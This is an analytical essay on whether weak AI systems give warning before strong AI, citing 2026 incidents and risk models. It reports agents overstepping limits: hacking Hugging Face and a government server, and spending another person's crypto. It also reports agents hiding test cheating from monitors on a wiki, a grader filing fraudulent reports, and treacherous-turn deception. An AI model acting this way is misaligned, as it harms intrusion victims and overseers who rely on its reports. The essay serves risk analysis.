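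There were other cases besides the portal. In September, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* introduced six public reports of models acting in unexpected or concerning ways. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that there were 19 a month later. Most of the incidents took place in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later.

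In one case, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning, but it carried on. In another, an agent found publicly exposed details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it to finish a task, reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned".

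The nineteen cases OpenAI published show that rare behaviour matters more when agents run many times. If an agent does something seriously wrong once in 100 million runs, a developer that carries out two billion runs should expect about 20 such events. The cases do not give a failure rate, because OpenAI chose which ones to publish and may have missed others.

Training may also make the behaviour more common. Forlini quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who argues that OpenAI's automatic scoring probably rewarded successful cheating that it failed to detect. In the hospital case, the grading program marked some of the agent's answers correct and others incorrect, but did not consistently flag how the agent got the data.

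### Agents that influence one another

In early 2026, people could watch large numbers of agents interact on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) describes agents there writing posts, comments and replies much as people do on Reddit. According to *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026), total interaction grew with network size at a rate similar to that on human networks, but attention was extremely concentrated. The top 10% of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions, or about eight or nine times as many each as the average agent outside that group. A bad instruction from one of these agents could therefore reach many others quickly.

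Moltbook is weak evidence of how agents behave on their own, because some of their apparent behaviour may have come from people. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites a report by the security company Wiz that an exposed database had revealed millions of access keys and that any human could control the network.

A clearer case, though not a planned study, came from agents with accounts on a real website. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, describes how OpenAI's agents used an almost abandoned programming wiki as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, exchanging tips on cheating in their tests and hiding the cheating from human monitors. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the site had received about 20 edits in the previous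 decade. When moderators began deleting the pages, one agent told the others where to find a backup.

The most serious known case began in the same way. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on difficult security problems and meant each to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how the agents found a way to leave messages for one another, gained access to the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to their test.

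Impossible tasks were a common trigger. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems in the test, about 22%, but those problems made up 93% of the ones the agents discussed on their message board. Agents pooled their work, divided it among themselves and sometimes dropped their own tasks to help the group. One agent hesitated over an unauthorised action, then went ahead after another agent, which had no authority to approve it, wrote "GO". Others refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

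The group was far from competent. The agents had already used the internal service that carried their messages so heavily that it crashed. They also got in one another's way. Most continued the attack after they had the answer they needed, because they wrongly believed the scoring required more. Almost all of these details come from OpenAI. Nolan reports that the company set the terms of an outside investigation, which covered only about a week and gave the investigators a few days in its offices.

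Some of these cases required skill in breaking into computers that most adults, and most programmers, do not have, so the agents were not weaker than people at everything.

| Case | Skill the agents needed | Known result |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Finding and combining unknown security flaws | Broad access to servers and some private data |
| Medicare portal | Finding a way into a government server | Access to non-public statistics |
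| Hospital beds | Getting past access controls | An unauthorised download of 24 years of data |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | Using details that were already public | One unauthorised payment |
| German wiki | Editing pages that anyone could edit | Thousands of unwanted edits |

A sub-human system could plausibly have caused the last two cases, which did the least damage. The more serious cases show what can happen when a system is highly skilled at one thing but has poor judgement about what it is allowed to do. They are weak evidence of how dangerous a system would be if it were mediocre at everything, including security.

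### Ten thousand copies with the same fault

Copies can fail together even if they never exchange a message. Suppose a company runs 10,000 copies of an agent, and each has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day, so that ten fail a day on average. If the failures have separate causes, the daily number will stay fairly close to ten, but many copies could fail at once if they share a cause, such as a date that the model misreads or a web page that misleads every copy.

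| Cause of failures | Most days | Unusual days |
|---|---|---|
| Separate for each copy | About 10 failures | More than 20 failures, less than once a year |
| 90% of the risk is separate and 10% is common | About 9 failures | All 10,000 fail, about every 27 years |
| One common trigger | No failures | All 10,000 fail, about every three years |

If the company's staff can repair 50 failures a day, they can easily handle systems that fail separately. But they would need 200 days to catch up if a shared fault made the systems fail together.

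Testing can also make the more dangerous arrangement look safer. When failures have separate causes, a year's trial produces about 3,650 of them for engineers to study, but when they share a single trigger, the trial has about a 69% chance (0.999³⁶⁵) of producing none.

Even a weak connection between copies matters. If ρ is the correlation between any two copies' failures, the standard deviation of the daily total is

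√(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)).

If each of 10,000 copies has a one in 1,000 risk of failing, the standard deviation of the number of failures is about 3 when the correlation between failures, ρ, is zero. It rises to about 32 when ρ is 0.01, and to about 316 when ρ is 1, meaning that the copies all fail together or not at all. Message boards like the ones OpenAI's agents built would raise ρ, because they make one agent's bad idea available to all the others.

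Buying systems from different companies reduces the problem only if the systems don't rely on the same information. In October 2026 a fake video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, accused James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate, of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* reports that Google and Microsoft AI tools, which had a source in common, repeated the video's falsehoods.

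### Copies on the defending side

Defenders can run copies too. AI has already helped find security flaws in OpenSSL, as METR's survey of discoveries showed, and the people who maintain a program can search it for flaws before attackers do. If both sides use the same model, the attacker's copies will tend to miss the same flaws as the defender's, which helps the defender.

Still, an attacker needs only one flaw. If a program has 20 and the defender's copies independently find each with a probability of 90%, the chance of finding them all is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. At 99%, it rises to 82%. Someone then has to install the repairs, so people may slow the defence even when the machines are fast. OpenAI's warning about the Medicare portal sat unnoticed in an inbox for almost 36 hours, and the agency didn't confirm the flaw until the fifth day.

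Automatic monitoring looks more promising for accidents. OpenAI calculates that its current system for reading agents' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and controls it uses for ChatGPT could reduce agents' tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. Both figures come from tests run after the break-in, when the company knew what to look for. Monitors can also fail. On 6 October, an OpenAI model assigned to grade other models tried to file fraudulent reports of its findings.

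Schroeder and colleagues doubt that friendly swarms could cancel out hostile swarms of false personas, because outrage tends to spread further online than careful argument and honest campaigners cannot impersonate or deceive people. They prefer systems that detect suspicious coordination, which would at least make attacks more expensive. Velez and colleagues point out that a chatbot's covert persuasion has to appear in its answers, so outside auditors could ask it the same questions repeatedly and look for a change.

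Defence therefore works best where the defender controls the system under attack and can act quickly. It protects individuals less well, because each has to recognise a fraud or a fake crowd with little help.

### Whether weak systems could cause a catastrophe

A catastrophe here means deaths on a very large scale or the lasting loss of services that a society depends on. Fraud and propaganda can do great harm and still fall far short of that. If a capable person directs the AI systems, the systems' own planning ability matters less, but large amounts of mediocre work must still be enough to carry out the plan. Sabotage that depends on rare expertise does not divide easily into small tasks, so thousands of unskilled copies would add little.

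A single agent's access limits how much harm it can cause by accident. An agent that can only edit a wiki cannot do much, but one that controls a dam could kill people with a simple mistake. In that case, the agent's intelligence matters far less than the decision to connect it to the dam.

A shared fault is the most plausible way for weak systems to cause a catastrophe by themselves, because it requires no plan. A fault in 10,000 copies that answer questions about bills would cause the company serious but temporary trouble, but the same fault in copies that set drug doses in 10,000 hospital wards could kill many patients before anyone understood what was happening. This could happen only if people gave identical systems control of something vital and no person or separate program could step in. The systems' weakness is a reason not to do that, but low prices and a trial without errors could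 persuade people to do it anyway.

Deliberately taking power from people is much harder. A group of machines would have to hide for a long time, obtain resources and respond to people trying to stop it. OpenAI's agents had exceptional technical skill, but they still crashed their own means of communication and continued an attack that gained them nothing. Agents worse at both hacking and planning would be less likely to succeed.

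It is uncertain whether many weak agents can together plan as well as a person, as the patchwork hypothesis implies. Testing one copy would not reveal whether they can. OpenAI concluded that its agents achieved much more by sharing work than any one of them might have alone. None of the 2026 cases shows a group of weak agents planning as well as a person, but developers did not expect their agents to form groups at all.

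## Whether weaker systems give warning and time to prepare

The AI agents that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 did limited damage, and their developers learned things about them that testing had not revealed. The main reason to hope that a period of weak general AI will make stronger AI safer is that weak systems fail while people can still repair the damage and switch them off. Developers can then correct their methods, and governments can write rules, before a failure becomes irreversible. This works only if a system with harmful aims reveals them while it is weak and people act on the warning before AI becomes strong.

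### The treacherous turn

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom doubts that a weak system would give itself away. Suppose developers accidentally build an AI with an aim that conflicts with what people want. If it shows this aim too early, they will reprogram it or shut it down, so a system that understands its position has a reason to behave well until nobody can stop it. Bostrom calls the change in behaviour that follows a treacherous turn. Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, divide the process into stages:

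1. At a low level of intelligence, the AI can do only simple tasks that people want done, so its different aims have no effect.
2. At an intermediate level, it realises that its aims differ from people's, that they would shut it down if they knew, and that it can successfully pretend to share their aims.
3. At a high level, it takes control and does what it wanted all along.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) compares this with *King Lear*. Lear divides his kingdom according to how much his daughters say they love him, and the two who flatter him turn on him once they have the land.

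Early accidents could make people more confident in AI. In a passage reprinted as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a driverless truck that crashes and a military drone that fires at civilians. Investigators blame the AI's poor judgement, companies build smarter systems, and accidents become rarer. People conclude that smarter AI is safer. They are right until a system is smart enough to have a reason to deceive them, after which greater intelligence makes it more dangerous. By then, critics have a record of false alarms and large industries depend on the technology.

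An AI can turn on people without having secretly planned to. Bostrom also describes an AI whose aim is to make its sponsor happy. While it is weak, it can do this only by being helpful and earning money. Later it works out that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more effective. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* adds that an agent may do best by trading with people while it is weak, but may do better by taking what it wants once it is strong. In both cases the early good behaviour could be honest, so even an AI that was very bad at lying would give no warning.

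Where a system does have something to hide, a test is informative only if the system would probably fail it. Suppose 10% of systems have harmful aims, every safe system passes, and a harmful one passes with probability *m*. The share of harmful systems among those that pass is

0.1*m* ÷ (0.1*m* + 0.9).

| Chance that a harmful system passes | Harmful systems among those that pass |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% |
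| 50% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% |

Weak systems are worth testing because harmful ones often fail the test. Once a harmful system can always pass, passing is no evidence that a system is safe, and repeating the test does not help. But a reliable result for a weak system applies only to that system, and its stronger successor may have different aims.

### The sordid stumble

Ben Goertzel, who has spent much of his career trying to build AGI, thinks Bostrom exaggerates the danger. In *Superintelligence* (2015), a review with the same title as Bostrom's book, he accepts that nobody can rule out a treacherous turn but sees no reason to think one especially likely.

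Goertzel gives his main argument in an essay on the website of the IEET, a think tank concerned with emerging technologies. He argues that a machine with limited computing power will find it much easier to acquire human values than to fake them, because a liar has to keep every lie consistent with all the others, which quickly becomes complicated. He points out that people who live in a foreign culture often end up adopting it sincerely instead of pretending to. His 2016 paper, *Infusing Advanced AGIs with Human-Like Value Systems*, makes the same argument about systems that people teach through experience while the systems' intelligence rises towards the human level.

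Baum and colleagues coined the phrase "sordid stumble" in 2017 for a view that Goertzel held but had not named. They define it as the claim that an AI without the values people want will reveal this by its behaviour before it can deceive them. On this account, the AI will probably do something objectionable before it learns that people object or how to fake better behaviour. People would still be smarter than the AI at that stage, so they could see what is wrong and reprogram it or shut it down.

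Goertzel's argument depends on the machine having little computing power to spare, which is less realistic now than in 2016 because reasoning models have much more room to work out a consistent lie. Another difficulty, raised on LessWrong, is that many kinds of task reward a system for being more capable, but few reward it for having exactly the same goals as a person, so ability could improve faster than values.

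Baum and colleagues also built the disagreement into a risk model. They hold some of its factors fixed, which leaves the probability of catastrophe as

*P* = *P*₃ × *P*₄ × *P*₅,

where *P*₃ is the chance that people fail to contain the AI, *P*₄ the chance that they fail to give it safe goals, and *P*₅ the chance that it does not develop safe goals by itself. The stumble matters for *P*₃, because people can contain an AI more easily if they discover its aims early. To take invented figures, suppose containment fails 90% of the time if the treacherous turn is the right account and 30% of the time if the stumble is. Somebody who gives the two accounts equal weight would put *P*₃ at 60%, which makes the total risk a third lower than it would be if the turn were certain. The risk would not disappear even if the stumble were certain, because people can notice a problem and still fail to contain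 it.

### Which ability comes first

Whether weaker systems give warning of deception depends mainly on whether a system recognises that it has a reason to deceive before it can fool the people watching it. If it does, it will lie clumsily for a while, and people will catch some of the lies. If it learns to deceive well first, it can lie competently the first time it recognises a reason to, and nobody will see a failed attempt.

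Small children usually have a reason to deceive before they have the skill, as when a child with chocolate on its face denies having eaten any. Language models might acquire the skill first, because the human writing they learn from contains plenty of convincing lies. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) finds good evidence that models can deceive when told to, and some evidence that they also do so spontaneously. In one experiment, researchers told a model to manage a stock portfolio, put it under pressure to perform and gave it an insider tip. When the model later reported to its manager, it sometimes hid its use of the tip. It wrote in its reasoning that it could not admit to trading on inside information, so anyone who read the reasoning would have caught it.

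The motive to deceive and the skill to do it well may also emerge close together. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) cites Thilo Hagendorff's finding that advanced language models could understand and induce deception, while earlier, less capable models could not. Nobody had trained the models to deceive. If better reasoning produces both the motive and the skill, the period in which systems try to deceive but do it badly could be short.

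The incidents of 2026 look more like stumbles than like a treacherous turn. OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating from human monitors, but they discussed it on a wiki that anyone could read. Poor long-term memory should also make it hard for current systems to keep up a complicated set of lies. Still, these cases are an imperfect test of the two accounts. The agents mostly broke rules to finish tasks, which does not show that they had lasting aims of their own. Any deceptions that succeeded would also be missing from the record, because nobody would have discovered them.

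A stumble is also useless as a warning if nobody is looking. Baum and colleagues note that an AI with little skill at deception could still succeed if people made little effort to detect it, and the agents used the wiki for about two months. Suppose a system makes a revealing mistake with probability *q* on each run, and people notice each mistake with probability *v*. Over *n* runs, the chance that they notice at least one is

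1 − (1 − *qv*)ⁿ.

| Runs | Chance of a revealing mistake | Chance of noticing it | Chance of at least one warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 63% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | over 99.9% |

Large numbers of copies therefore help the people supervising them, provided that mistakes are independent and somebody reads the records.

Goertzel suggests that researchers use AIs below human level to find out when treacherous turns occur, without waiting for a stumble. They could test, for example, whether an AI's relationship with its creators makes a difference. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* also supports such research, arguing that restricting research on deception would not prevent deceptive AI and would leave people less able to detect it. The paper concludes that deceptive behaviour can survive safety training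 intended to remove it, so developers who see a stumble may not know how to correct its cause.

### How much time a warning leaves

Even an obvious failure by a weaker system is of limited use as a warning if strong AI arrives soon afterwards. If the weak stage lasts for time *T*, and the first clear warning comes a fraction *f* of the way through, people have (1 − *f*)*T* left to respond.

The European Union's AI Act shows how long detailed legislation can take. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*), and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The table compares these intervals with some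 of the crossing times discussed earlier.

| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in; the Commission asks for information | About 3 months |
| OpenAI discloses the break-in; the Commission opens a formal investigation, at the earliest | About 5 months |
| AI makes the illustrative step from a chimpanzee-sized to a human-sized brain | 13 months, or under 7 at the doubled pace |
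| AI mathematics goes from the bottom of the human range to research level | About 2 years |
| AI goes from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks, in Davidson's median simulation | 2.9 years |
| The Commission proposes the AI Act; it gains the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models | 5.3 years |
| Chess programs go from beginner to champion | 49 years |

The rows about AI cover different distances, so none of them gives the length of the weak stage, but they help show what people could do in a stage of a given length. If the stage lasted 2.9 years and the warning came halfway through, people would have about 17 months. That is enough for an investigation under an existing law, but much too short for another law like the AI Act. If the stage lasted 13 months, they would have about six and a half months, and the Commission would barely have opened a case. A law that took as long as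 the AI Act could be ready in time after a halfway warning only if the weak stage lasted more than ten years. Davidson's simulations occasionally produced crossings that long.

The 5.3 years is not a minimum, because governments can act faster in an emergency and the AI Act covers far more than agents that break into computers. Legislators can also start before a serious failure. The Commission's original proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models, but legislators added them during the negotiations, and the rules were already in effect when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A short weak stage is therefore a strong reason to prepare laws, inspectors and reporting systems in advance, even though rule-writers then have to guess what a failure will look like.

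### What followed the failures of 2026

The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information in October 2026. The requests covered the Hugging Face break-in and an Anthropic test in which a Claude model reached the internet and attacked three organisations. The Commission wanted to know whether the attacks had affected anyone in the EU. Stanciuc reports that formal investigations could begin in December or slip to January, although a spokesperson said on the record only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

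Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, since it exempts research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that people familiar with the Commission's plans think the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but that lawyers dispute that the law reaches so far. The answer matters for early warning because developers are likely to see dangerous behaviour first in their own tests. If the exemption covers those tests, the law will be weakest where a warning would be most useful, and closing the gap would require more legislation.

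Other responses in 2026 were mainly about AI speeding up its own development. On 28 July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They wanted the ability to slow development later rather than an immediate halt.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international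 agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a dedicated British law. Agreement among many countries would cover more developers than a British law could, but it may take longer.

The most specific proposal is Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He opposes a general pause but calls for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside AI companies and a government power to block risky training. He also proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

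The Medicare break-in gives some idea of what a wait of that length could achieve. OpenAI did not tell the responsible agency until day 83, so a 60-day wait starting at the break-in would have ended before the agency knew about it, and a 90-day wait would have left the agency one week to respond. The wait would work better if evaluators read the records from the first day, as Amodei also proposes.

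How much this would lengthen the weak stage depends on how often much stronger models appear. If a company built one every six months, an extra 60 to 90 days would lengthen each cycle by a third to a half. The actual delay would probably be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the older model in the meantime.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry shaping regulation to serve its own interests. The suspicion is reasonable because Amodei runs one of the leading companies, the heads of several rivals had backed his earlier call for a slowdown, and a large company can absorb the cost of assessments and resident evaluators more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would mostly restrict the companies with the strongest models, including his own.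 Whether the plan protects large companies would depend on details such as the size at which the duties begin and who appoints the evaluators. Even if it does benefit Amodei's company, it could still make AI safer.

By early December, these responses were still requests, plans and proposals. They show that visible failures and rapid progress can get governments' attention within months, but not yet that this attention leads to effective limits in time.

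### Whether early, gradual deployment is safer

Supporters of gradual deployment want companies to release weak systems early and improve them in small steps. OpenAI argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) that a gradual transition gives people and institutions time to understand what is happening and adapt. Millions of users also find rare faults that a smaller trial would miss, because they try things no tester would think of. If developers kept every system private until it was very strong, the public would face its first serious AI failure with no experience of smaller ones.

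One objection is that deployment speeds up the race to build stronger systems. Each useful product brings in money for larger training runs and shows competitors what is possible, which is the investment loop in Davidson's model. Early release can therefore both bring the warning forward and shorten the weak stage. Suppose that without early release the stage would last 36 months and the first clear warning would come after 24, leaving 12 months to respond. If early release brought the warning after only six months but cut the stage to 18, people would still have 12 months. They would gain time only if the stage shrank by less than the warning moved forward. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to know which is larger, so deployment is easier to defend alongside a rule that limits how quickly stronger systems can follow.

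Another objection is that people get used to small failures. In Bostrom's story of the trucks and drones, each accident seems like an ordinary fault that the next version will fix. OpenAI's 19 published cases could also teach people that AI failures are always minor. A partial answer comes from aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes because the same cause can produce either. People are more likely to learn from a failure, rather than merely get used to it, if somebody has the job of asking how much worse it could have been.

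Gradual release also exposes only the problems that occur after release. The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins both came from OpenAI's internal work, so customers using weaker public models could not have discovered either one. Outside evaluators with access to the company's records might have found them sooner, and a duty to report incidents would have alerted the Australian agency earlier.
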